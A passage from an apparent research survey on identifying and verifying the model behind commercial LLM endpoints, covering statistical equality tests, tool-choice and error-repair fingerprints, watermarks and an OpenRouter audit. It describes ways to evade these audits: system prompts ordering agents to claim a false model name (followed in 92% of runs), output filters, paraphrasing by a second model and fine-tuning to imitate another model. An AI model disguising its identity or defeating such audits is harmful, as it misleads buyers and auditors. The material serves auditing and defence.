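These results mostly don't cover system prompts with secrecy rules. Some of the service prompts in AdaptPrint may have contained such rules, but the study gives no separate figure for them. Pasquini and colleagues tested ways to block or replace revealing replies, but they did this by filtering the model's output rather than by putting instructions in the prompt.

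The other large gap is that these studies don't test models that use tools. White and colleagues call their assistants agents, but they only hold conversations. The term more commonly means a system that can search files, run programs or make purchases. Such an agent's prompt includes descriptions of its tools and the results of its earlier actions. LLMmap's retrieval frameworks come closest, since they also add outside text to the prompt, but the model still only has to write a reply.

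Identification is likely to be harder inside such an agent because much of what the model writes consists of commands in a fixed format, which leave little room for its usual phrases, and the user may see only a short report at the end. Some services also send different requests to different models, whereas AdaptPrint assumes that one model answers throughout. However, models may differ in which tools they choose and how they recover from errors, which could help identify them. None of these five studies measured such choices, so their accuracy figures should not be applied to agents.

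## Statistical tests of a claimed model, and the false alarms that hidden prompts cause

Buyers usually need to verify the model rather than identify it, because the seller has already named it. The buyer puts the same questions to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then runs a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

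In an invented example, the buyer asks the trusted copy and the endpoint to name a smell, four times each. The trusted copy returns "lavender" every time and the endpoint returns "petrichor" every time. To see how easily chance could produce this difference, the buyer mixes the eight answers and deals them at random into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to do this, and only two put all the lavenders in one group and all the petrichors in the other. If both sets of answers came from the same source, a difference this large would turn up 2/70, or 2.9%, of the time. Most of these tests reject the seller's claim when this figure, called the p-value, is below 5%, so the endpoint fails.

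Suppose instead that the trusted copy had said "lavender" three times and "petrichor" once, and the endpoint had said "lavender" once and "petrichor" three times. Then 34 of the 70 deals would produce a difference at least as large, and the buyer would have no reason to be suspicious.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the endpoint runs the model in the same way as the trusted copy. The test compares how often the two sources give each answer, and a hidden prompt can change these frequencies even if the weights are identical. A detected difference therefore does not prove that the model was substituted. Asking more questions makes this kind of false alarm more likely, because the test gets better at detecting the prompt's effect.

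### Comparing replies character by character

The tests differ mainly in what they compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared passages of text. They asked each source to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, about ten times each, and stopped each continuation after 50 tokens. Their test lines up two continuations of the same snippet and counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. The distance between the sources is

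average matches within the trusted copy's replies + average matches within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average matches between the two

If replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but replies from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Randomly relabelling the replies then shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

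A test's power is the share of real differences that it detects. When it compared tokens, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked (given a slight statistical bias that makes their text recognisable). But commercial endpoints often return plain text, so an auditor usually has to compare characters, which is harder. Gao and colleagues report the following results for the character-based test when the claimed model was Llama 3.1 8B.

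| What the endpoint really served | Share of tests that rejected it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| OLMo 7B | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Claimed model, compressed to 4 bits | 100% |
| Claimed model, watermarked | 32% |
| Claimed model, compressed to 8 bits | 7% |

The test detects the 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, hardly more than the 5% false-alarm rate it allows, so in practice it can't distinguish that copy from the original model.

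In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four Llama models. They set a stricter limit of 1% and counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. A swapped model could explain this, but so could a lower randomness setting, because Perplexity's replies were unusually alike. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.

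When a test compares text by position, a missing space at the start of one reply moves every later character one place to the left, so two otherwise identical replies hardly match. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found this problem with a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. Gao and colleagues' test rejected the endpoint every time until Zhu and colleagues restored the missing space, which lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

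### Ranking a reply among the model's own

Zhu and colleagues' own test asks how typical the endpoint's replies would be of the claimed model. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user messages to the endpoint, once each, and collects 100 replies to each message from a trusted copy.
2. The trusted copy scores every reply. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens by probability and notes the rank of the token that the reply actually used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A reply whose tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 8th scores about 0.79, and one that always used the likeliest token scores 0.
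3. For each message, the auditor finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the trusted copy's 100. If 73 of them score lower, its position is 0.73.
4. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, its 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they depart from an even spread and rejects the claim if chance would rarely produce such a departure.

A dishonest provider would find this test hard to spot, because the messages come from real conversations and none is repeated. But the auditor needs the trusted copy's probabilities for every token, so Zhu and colleagues limit the method to models with public weights.

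### Comparing choices of tool

Both tests depend on the wording of replies, which system prompts can easily change. Wang and colleagues designed AgentProv to compare the model's actions instead. They reasoned that a hidden prompt might change how a model writes without changing which tool it picks. Some services for agents also return only the model's tool commands, so a text test has nothing to compare.

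In one of AgentProv's probes, the user asks the model to "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm." The model can choose from four tools called create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. All four have the same description, so the choice reflects only the model's preference. AgentProv shuffles the tools each time so a habit of picking the first one does not affect the result. It also records replies that use no tool or contain a malformed command.

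For each probe, AgentProv calculates how often the trusted copy and the endpoint chose each tool. Suppose the trusted copy chose three tools in shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the endpoint in shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The distance is the sum of the squared differences:

(0.8 − 0.2)² + (0.1 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.36 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.72

Identical shares give a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 2. AgentProv combines the distances from 20 probes, each repeated 50 times, and compares the result with the results from 1,000 random relabellings.

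Under matching conditions, AgentProv works about as well as the text tests. Wang and colleagues compared 36 models with public weights and up to 14 billion parameters. AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank test each rejected all 630 pairs of different models. When both samples came from the same model, the rank test raised two false alarms and the other two methods raised none.

AgentProv also separated nine OpenAI models from one another, using OpenAI's official API as the trusted copy. Replacing the tool names with random neutral ones did not change its verdicts on a smaller set of 12 models, so the names alone cannot explain its success.

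### The same weights under a different system message

Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden prompts cause false alarms by comparing each of five small models with itself. The trusted copy and the supposed endpoint had the same weights, settings and chat format, so every rejection was a false alarm about the model. The trusted copy had no system message. The endpoint's system message was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

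They also adapted LLMmap for this experiment. Instead of naming a model, the adapted version tested whether two sets of replies differed in meaning.

| Test | Single space | Generic sentence | Customer-service prompt | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Adapted LLMmap | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
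| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models when the system prompt was a single blank space. The space carries no instruction, but sending it adds a system message to the text that the model processes, and that was apparently enough to change the replies. The rank test rejected fewer models with the blank space but rejected every model under the customer-service prompt. AgentProv's only false alarm was for Gemma 3 1B, which changed the format of its tool commands under the longest prompt.

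Even if the 15 trials were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. They were not fully independent, because each model appears three times, and Gemma alone accounts for nine of the 22 false alarms in the table. The largest of the five models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that most buyers pay for. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often harmless prompts cause false alarms in text tests of commercial services, though it is good evidence that a harmless prompt can cause one.

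A second experiment tested six models, including two larger ones with seven and eight billion parameters. A prompt asking the model to be helpful, harmless and honest caused no false alarms from AgentProv, four from Model Equality Testing and six from the rank test. The other prompt came from software for running agents and told the model to make one correctly formed call from a fixed list of tools. With this prompt, AgentProv raised two false alarms, and the text tests again raised four and six. Tool choices are therefore less stable when the hidden instructions are about tools, as they often would be in an agent.

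Much larger and newer models can also trigger false alarms. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested a method that asks a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. It asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. It then combines the five p-values so that one very strong difference can outweigh several weak ones. The method separated 16 recent models well, and each audit cost less than five cents for the four models that the researchers priced.

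Miao and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed its instructions or settings. The minor changes included a neutral system prompt, "helpful assistant" wording and shorter limits on replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits under these changes, but some of them made GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash fail often. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under each of the larger changes, which included a neutral persona and a long passage of neutral context. Some of the other large changes, such as telling the model to always pick the first option, would obviously defeat this kind of test.

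The result also casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation for AgentProv's stability, which is that prompts shift a choice between fixed options less easily than the wording of a reply. Miao and colleagues' test also compares choices between fixed options, and harmless prompts still shifted them. Preferences between tools may be more stable than preferences between colours, but checking this would require running AgentProv on large models under hidden prompts, which neither study did.

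### Nine endpoints with unknown contents

Wang and colleagues also tried the three tests on nine endpoints sold through OpenRouter, using their own copies of the claimed models as references. They could not see what the endpoints actually served. They looked for signs of hidden prompts by checking whether each endpoint counted more input tokens than the messages should have contained.

| Claimed model | Extra tokens | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
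|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None found | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Qwen3 8B | None found | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
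| Gemma 3 4B | None found | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mistral Nemo | None found | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

AgentProv accepted seven endpoints, the rank test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with hidden prompts causing the text tests to reject endpoints, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

The correlation between extra tokens and rejection is weak. Model Equality Testing rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens, but also three of the four without them. The rank test rejected four of the five with extra tokens and three of the four without. Many of the rejections must therefore have a cause other than a detected prompt, such as compressed weights, different software or a substituted model. An ordinary system prompt would also add more than one token, so a single extra token may only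 reflect a difference in formatting. AgentProv's seven acceptances could all be correct, or some could be misses.

### Compressed copies and partial substitution

A test can avoid false alarms by being insensitive, but it then risks missing real changes, such as the replacement of a model with a compressed copy. In 2025, researchers who trained text classifiers to tell original models from compressed copies found that the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. A copy with the same training keeps nearly all the original's patterns of wording, so a classifier that relies on those patterns finds little difference between the two.

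The statistical tests detect heavily compressed copies of a model more often than lightly compressed ones. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the rank test caught an endpoint that used a compressed copy for some of its replies, averaged over every share from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, all three tests accepted 8-bit copies of two models. The text tests rejected both 4-bit copies, but AgentProv accepted the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B. Whether that counts as a miss depends on whether the buyer paid for the model version or for the exact weights.

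A dishonest provider can also send only a share ρ of requests to a cheaper model. Each difference in the endpoint's tool choices is then ρ times what it would be if every request went to that model, and because AgentProv squares the differences, the distance shrinks by a factor of ρ². With half the requests substituted, the distance of 0.72 in the earlier example falls to 0.18. With a tenth substituted, it falls to 0.0072, which could easily be lost in random variation.

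In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentProv detected that GPT-4o mini had been substituted for GPT-4o when the smaller model answered at least 60% of requests, but not when it answered half. A provider could therefore have saved money by sending half its requests to GPT-4o mini and still passed. The 2025 study of compressed copies likewise found that equality tests lost power when only some requests went to another model.

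The problem gets worse when a test also has to tolerate honest differences between providers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, set thresholds that let a claimed model pass under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, with different sampling settings, levels of compression and penalties for repetition, and one default system prompt. They adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank test to the same standard. With 200 requests to endpoints that gave short replies, neither test ever detected a provider that substituted 10% of its replies.

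Mei and colleagues' own method looks for a few odd replies among many ordinary ones. They reasoned that a change of settings tends to shift all of an endpoint's replies together, while partial substitution adds individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Using a copy of the claimed model, the method calculates for each reply

z = (how surprising the reply is − how surprising the model's replies should be on average) / standard deviation

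It first adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores centre on zero, which removes much of the shared shift. It then counts the replies with z above 3. In the test of short replies from Qwen3.8 27B, an endpoint failed if more than seven of its 200 replies exceeded that threshold.

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The method was weakest when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In one such case, with long replies served from the developer's own platform, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the replies.

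Hidden prompts were a problem for this method too. Mei and colleagues had left one Qwen endpoint out of the honest group because its provider openly adds its own system prompt. The method rejected this endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The legitimate set-ups included a default system prompt, but that was evidently not enough for the test to accept a different one.

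### Whether a changed prompt should count

It is debatable whether those rejections were mistakes. Buyers pay for a service, and a hidden prompt can make it give shorter answers, refuse more often or follow the buyer's own instructions less well. If the provider advertised direct access to the model, a test that detects the added prompt has found a real departure from what the provider sold. Miao and colleagues accordingly say their audit assesses an endpoint's behaviour and does not verify its weights.

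Safety is another reason to want a sensitive test. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included hidden prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The rank test detected these 86% to 90% of the time on average, far more often than it detected any compressed copy. A test that ignored system prompts would pass such an endpoint, because the endpoint runs exactly the weights the provider advertised.

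But a rejection does not show what changed, and the possible causes have very different consequences for the provider. Take again the 100 endpoints, four of which serve a substitute model, and suppose 30 of the 96 honest ones have a harmless hidden prompt. A test that rejects two-thirds of those 30 would flag 20 honest providers and at most four dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues warn that even a rejection by AgentProv is not proof of substitution or misconduct.

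An auditor can also use the same kind of test to look for a changed prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which applies the idea to audits of political bias, describes a method called Prompt Detective. This method runs one model under two system prompts, compares the replies by meaning, and uses random relabelling to decide whether the two groups differ. A difference shows that the prompt has changed, because the model is known to be the same. To conclude that the model has changed, an auditor would likewise need to know that the prompt is the same, which a hidden prompt prevents.

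Combining a text test with AgentProv can narrow down the cause of a rejection. If the text test rejects an endpoint and AgentProv accepts it, a changed prompt or minor compression is more likely than a different model. If both reject it, substitution becomes more likely, but a long prompt or instructions about tools could have the same effect. If both accept it, the provider may still be sending a small share of requests to a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass does not guarantee faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

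If a provider discloses its system prompt, the buyer can run a much better check by repeating the test with the trusted copy under the same prompt. If the difference disappears, the prompt is enough to explain it. If the difference remains, the disclosed prompt is not the whole explanation, and the buyer can ask about the weights, the settings and any text the provider left out.

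## Experiments with instructions written to hide the model

The prompts that caused false alarms in verification tests were ordinary ones, and any disguise was accidental. Other researchers have written system prompts to hide a model, then tested whether an auditor could still recognise it. These prompts easily change the name a model gives and can change its writing style, but they have had much less effect on how it uses tools.

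### Open models posing as GPT-4o

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, simulated a provider that sells access to GPT-4o but secretly runs a cheaper model. They built agents on five open models: two sizes of Llama 3, two of Qwen2.5, and Mistral 7B. A system prompt instructed each agent to claim to be GPT-4o and hide its real identity. The real GPT-4o was the sixth candidate. All the agents had the same three tools, which rejected any command with a formatting error.

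Four methods then tried to name the model. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| Perplexity (which candidate finds the text least surprising) | 52.6% |
| How often the agent made each kind of repair after an error | 77.0% |
| AgentTrace (the first error and the order of the repairs) | 96.0% |

The style classifier recognised the real GPT-4o 94% of the time but the disguised models only 12% to 24% of the time. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 40% of the disguised models as GPT-4o and confused most of the others with one another.

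AgentTrace relies on the mistakes an agent makes when the auditor asks it to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool command. One string was an identifier with an invisible character in the middle. GPT-4o usually copied it correctly, but both Llama models often added a line break after the invisible character, which made the command invalid. The tool returned an error and the agent tried again. When retrying, Llama 3 8B often cut the string short, which caused a different error and more failed attempts. Llama 3 70B more often rewrote the line break in a form the tool accepts, and the command worked.

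The first error mostly reflects the model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Each model family in the study has its own tokeniser, and a string that one cuts cleanly may be cut awkwardly by another. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between two tokenisers on a given string as

D = 1 − (cuts that both make / cuts that either makes)

If one tokeniser cuts a string after the 3rd, 5th and 8th characters and another after the 3rd, 6th and 8th, they share two of the four distinct cuts, so D is 0.5. Strings with a higher D tended to produce a larger gap in failure rates between models of different families (correlation 0.54). When the researchers chose strings without considering D, AgentTrace's accuracy fell to 84.5%.

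Llama 3 8B and 70B share a tokeniser, so they often make the same first error. Accuracy was 66.8% with the first error alone, almost exactly what a method would score if it always recognised the family and guessed between the two sizes at random. Adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93% for the two Llama models and 97% for the two Qwen models.

To use the repairs, AgentTrace estimates how likely each model is to follow one repair with another:

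P(repairs) = P(first repair | first error) × P(second repair | first repair) × …

Each probability also depends on the model and on the original error. Suppose that after a formatting error the 8B model cuts the string short 70% of the time and the 70B model 20% of the time. If the command fails again, the 8B model cuts it again 60% of the time and the 70B model 30%. The probability of two cuts in a row is then 0.42 for the 8B model and 0.06 for the 70B model, which favours the 8B model by 7 to 1. In the real tests, accuracy was 65.2% with one string and 92.8% with ten.

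### Why a disguise leaves these habits alone

A system prompt can't change the tokeniser, which also splits the system prompt itself into tokens. A prompt could change the model's repair habits by telling it how to respond to errors, but its author would need to know which habits identify the model, and the model would have to follow the new rules on every attempt. A model can also adopt GPT-4o's name and tone without changing how accurately it copies an invisible character.

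Zhao and colleagues compared an ordinary agent prompt with two defensive ones, one that denied the model's real identity and one that required strictly formatted output with nothing added. AgentTrace stayed above 94% accuracy with all three, while the style and perplexity methods became much less accurate with both defensive prompts. Neither defensive prompt addressed repairs, so the result shows only that common defensive prompts don't hide this evidence.

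The six models all date from 2024, and newer ones may copy awkward strings more reliably, which would leave fewer errors to analyse. The researchers also picked the strings by testing them on these same models. Every trial in the main test used all 50 strings in the pool. Accuracy could be lower with other strings or models.

The tools, error checks and retry rules also stayed the same throughout. These conditions fit a company that runs its own agent and suspects its supplier of switching the model, but someone chatting with Robin would not see the tool commands or error messages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that cleans up commands before they reach a tool could also remove some of the errors.

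### Imitating another model's choice of tools

Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv, which compares how often two models pick each of several equivalent tools, against a more informed disguise. They tried to pass off GPT-4o mini as GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 mini as GPT-5.4, using system prompts that gave the smaller models increasing amounts of information about the model to imitate. The table shows the distance from the genuine model, in hundred-thousandths. The last row comes from a related test in which the genuine model answered every request.

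| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini as GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 mini as GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Name of the claimed model | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Its overall pattern of tool choices | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Examples of its choices on other tasks | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Genuine model, for comparison | 0.75 | 0.35 |

AgentProv rejected the smaller models every time. The name made almost no difference, and the more detailed prompts moved the smaller models further from their targets. Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the smaller models applied a general pattern to every task, whereas the real model's preferences vary from task to task.

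This test measures whether GPT-4o mini can impersonate GPT-4o, which requires reproducing GPT-4o's particular preferences. Avoiding recognition as GPT-4o mini is easier, because the model only has to depart from its own preferences. System prompts can cause such departures, since instructions about tools made AgentProv reject two of six unchanged models. The imitation test is therefore weak evidence about whether an auditor could still identify the disguised model.

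Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the tool choices of a larger one. The small model passed on the tasks used in training but failed on 12 new ones, which suggests that auditors should keep some of their probes private. Other tests have been easier to evade. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) got weaker models past several fingerprinting methods by fine-tuning them to imitate stronger ones.

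### Agents with orders to give a false name

In both of these studies, the auditor could choose the agent's tasks. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this isn't possible. A defender tries to identify the model behind an AI agent that is attacking a computer system. The defender sees only the requests and commands that reach the system, and can't question the agent or read its conversation.

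The solution was a set of decoy services that appear to hold valuable passwords. Before releasing anything, some decoys require the agent to name its model and write a few short texts, such as a notice about planned maintenance. This gives the defender a declared name and a writing sample. A simple classifier counts sequences of two to five characters in the sample and finds the closest match among 15 known models.

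When the agents had no instructions to hide their model, the name they declared identified it more reliably than their writing did. In a decoy that imitated a company's change-approval desk, the name identified the right model in 90% of runs and the writing in 54%, compared with 7% for guessing. In another decoy, the name was right in 88% of runs and the writing in 45%. The decoys worked partly because the request for a name looked like a normal part of connecting to the service. In a separate comparison, requesting the name this way obtained the real one in 14 of 15 runs. A prompt injection that asked for the same information failed in all 30 runs, and every agent recognised it as an injection.

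The researchers then told six of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to give a false name and never reveal their own. These models followed the instructions in 92% of runs.

| Evidence used | Accuracy without the order | Accuracy with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 81% | 77% |

The instruction to hide the model made the name it gave almost useless for identifying it, but reduced the classifier's accuracy on its writing by only four points, from 81%. That initial accuracy is unusually high, probably because the experiment used a single task and the classifier already had examples of each model performing it. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself.

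The accuracy of a method that trusted any plausible name also fell to 8%, even though the method could have used the writing. Accuracy recovered to 79% when the researchers changed the method to trust only the names of the 15 known models. This worked because all the false names were outside that list. A false name from the list would still have misled the method.

The order also covered only the models' identity, not their writing style. When Chen and colleagues compared very short replies, a request for a formal tone nearly hid a copied system prompt. The decoys collect longer texts, which may be harder to disguise, but the experiment does not show whether the classifier would still reach 77% if the agents changed their style.

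A defender can also identify the software that runs the agent. Another decoy recorded details such as how long the agent waited for a slow reply and whether it partly blanked out passwords when sending them back. In 92% of runs, the decoy used these details to identify which of four agent programs was in use. The details depend mainly on the program, so telling the model to hide its name should have little effect on them.

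### Filtering and rewriting the replies

An operator can also change replies after the model has written them. Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap against a filter designed with knowledge of the kinds of questions the tool sends. The filter replaced replies that named the model or its maker, or that contained typical refusal phrases. Some versions substituted a fixed sentence, and others a different model's answer to the same question.

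Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Another model's answer worked better than the fixed sentence because it pointed the classifier towards the wrong model. But replacing the affected probes with other kinds of question and retraining the classifier restored accuracy to roughly its original level.

Sets of 30 ordinary requests, such as summarising a paragraph or finding synonyms, reached about 90% accuracy with no filter in place. An operator of a general assistant could hardly block such requests without making the product useless. A narrow assistant like Robin could refuse most of them, so an investigator would need ordinary questions about phone plans.

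In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) had a second model reword every reply from the first to remove identifying features while keeping the meaning. They tested nine small open models, choosing the second model at random from the other eight each time. LLMmap's accuracy fell from 90–100% to 5–45%, depending on the model.

The result also depended on the instructions given to the second model. Across seven versions of these instructions, LLMmap identified the original model 24% to 47% of the time and the second model another 15% to 20% of the time. Random guessing among the nine models would be right 11% of the time, so even the version that hid the original best left some evidence of it.

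Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence could add up over repeated tests. Suppose LLMmap names the true model in 24 tests out of 100 and no other model in more than 15. Most of its answers are wrong, but it still names the true model most often. An operator who always used the same second model would make this harder, because LLMmap might name that model just as often.

An auditor might also recover much of the lost accuracy by training a classifier on rewritten text. Sun and colleagues kept accuracy above 90% this way, although with different models and a different classifier. LLMmap was trained on unaltered replies, so it probably failed partly because the rewritten text was unlike its training data.

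### Marks planted in training

A model's owner can prepare for disguises by training a hidden mark into the model before releasing it. Older methods teach the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. If a suspected service gives that reply, the owner has evidence that the service runs the model. However, a system prompt that changes the reply can remove this evidence.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, instead spread a faint statistical pattern over everything the model writes in response to one kind of request. They used requests in French. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division after each token. Training makes the model slightly favour green tokens when it answers in French. The owner later sends French questions to the suspicious service and counts the green tokens.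 In simplified form, the test is

z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where g is the share of green tokens in the replies, n is the number of tokens, and 0.25 is the share expected from an unmarked model. If 27% of the tokens are green, z is only about 1 after 500 tokens, which could easily be chance. After 50,000 tokens it is about 10. Gloaguen and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which requires a z of about 3.1. They used 1,000 questions for each check, at an estimated cost of $0.20.

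The experiments covered three models with between one and eight billion parameters, each under eight system prompts. Some prompts were ordinary, and two came from leaked GPT-5 instructions. The adversarial prompts included one that drastically changed the model's manner of speech, one that limited it to a single subject and one that ordered it to reply only in English. The French mark passed five out of five checks in all 24 combinations of model and prompt. A method with eight secret questions did so in 13 combinations, and one with 1,024 secret pairs of question and reply did so in only six.

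The mark could still be detected when the replies were mostly in English, because the French questions triggered a weaker version of it. It may have worked under the subject limit partly because the models didn't always follow that limit. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, refused only a quarter of plain off-topic questions in Lei and colleagues' tests. A model that answered every French question with the same short refusal would leave much less text to analyse.

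The mark made the French replies worse. Their scores from GPT-5 mini, on a ten-point scale, fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points, while scores for general questions and mathematics fell by less than 0.3. Accuracy on a French benchmark dropped by one to three percentage points. A weaker mark would reduce the damage but require more questions to detect.

Planted marks also help only the owner who planted them and anyone else who has the key. A buyer can't use them to identify an unmarked model behind a service. A host that controls the weights can attack a mark in more ways than someone who can only write a system prompt. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that worked at least partly against all ten fingerprinting schemes tested, most of which use planted marks.

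### What masking costs

A system prompt is the cheapest way to disguise a model because it needs no second model and adds only the cost of processing its own text, though the extra tokens may show up on the user's bill. A long list of secrecy rules can also make the model less reliable at following the operator's other instructions. Mu and colleagues found that models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows.

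Filters cost little to run but can remove useful answers. If Robin ran on a Google model, a filter that replaced every reply containing "Google" would also block help with Google accounts, which a phone company's customers often need. A filter that hides refusals is riskier if it substitutes another model's answer, because that model might comply with a harmful request the original refused. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a model's fingerprint is part of how it works, so an operator can't erase it completely without changing what the model does.

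Rewriting adds the cost of running a second model and delays the reply. Suppose each model writes 50 tokens a second and a reply has 300 tokens. Without rewriting, the user can start reading almost at once and has the full reply after six seconds. If the second model waits for the complete reply before rewording it, the user sees nothing for the first six seconds and has the full reply after about twelve. Kurian and colleagues did not report how long their rewriting took. They also tried using a third model to check the rewrites, but dropped it partly because it made the process much slower.

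The rewritten replies had an average similarity of about 0.96 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. That score could miss a small but serious error, such as a monthly price changing from £12 to £21. Kurian and colleagues note that rewriting loses the exact wording, which matters for computer code, quotations and legal terms. Exact wording matters even more in an agent's tool commands, where one changed character can cause an error, so rewriting is probably a poor way to hide the model behind an agent.

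Nasery and colleagues argue that rewriting makes little sense for someone who has stolen a good model, because preserving its quality requires another model that is just as good. The argument is weaker for a reseller that substitutes a cheap model for the advertised one. If the advertised model costs $10 per million tokens and the substitute and the rewriter cost $1 each, the reseller still saves $8. But the buyer gets the quality of the cheap models, so complaints may be a greater risk to the reseller than the cost of rewriting.

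A reseller that substitutes the model on only some requests also saves less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a reseller would have had to answer about four in ten requests with the real GPT-5.4 to get GPT-5.4 mini past AgentProv.

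## What audits of deployed services have found

An auditor of a commercial service usually doesn't know which model or system prompt is running, and so can't count mistakes the way researchers can in a laboratory test, where both are known. An odd result could come from a substituted model, a hidden prompt, a changed setting or a flaw in the test, and the auditor needs other evidence to tell which.

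### Ninety-six endpoints on OpenRouter

Parikh audited OpenRouter in October 2026. Several companies may host the same open model on OpenRouter, at prices that differ by up to thirty times. OpenRouter normally picks the host and can switch to another if the first one fails. Parikh turned this routing off so that every answer came from a known endpoint, then asked each of 104 endpoints the 96 one-word questions four times. The audit cost $7.20. Parikh could not score eight endpoints, which left 96 endpoints of 13 open models.

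Of these, 92 answered most like the model they claimed to serve. For the other four, the table gives the claimed model's rank among the 94 candidates and the verdict after several follow-up tests.

| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of claimed model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st | Different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Probably reasoning turned off |
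| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Unresolved |

Some mismatches were clearer than others. At a typical matching endpoint, the answers to each question were on average about five times as probable under the claimed model as under its closest rival. At the Maverick endpoint, they were about 1,100 times as probable under Gemma 4 as under Maverick. At the DeepSeek endpoint, they were only 1.3 times as probable under Qwen as under DeepSeek. A few of the 92 matches were about as close, with the answers slightly more probable under the claimed model.

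Parikh had collected the stored answers through OpenRouter's normal routing, so some could have come from the faulty endpoints themselves. To check for this error, Parikh scored the endpoints again, using answers from the claimed model's other matching hosts as the reference. All four mismatches remained, and the result changed for only one of the 91 matching endpoints that could be checked this way.

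The routing also affected ordinary customers. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a host, and the bills for four had the token counts of the endpoint that answered like Gemma 4. Customers could not have spotted this endpoint by its price, which was between those of the other two Maverick hosts.

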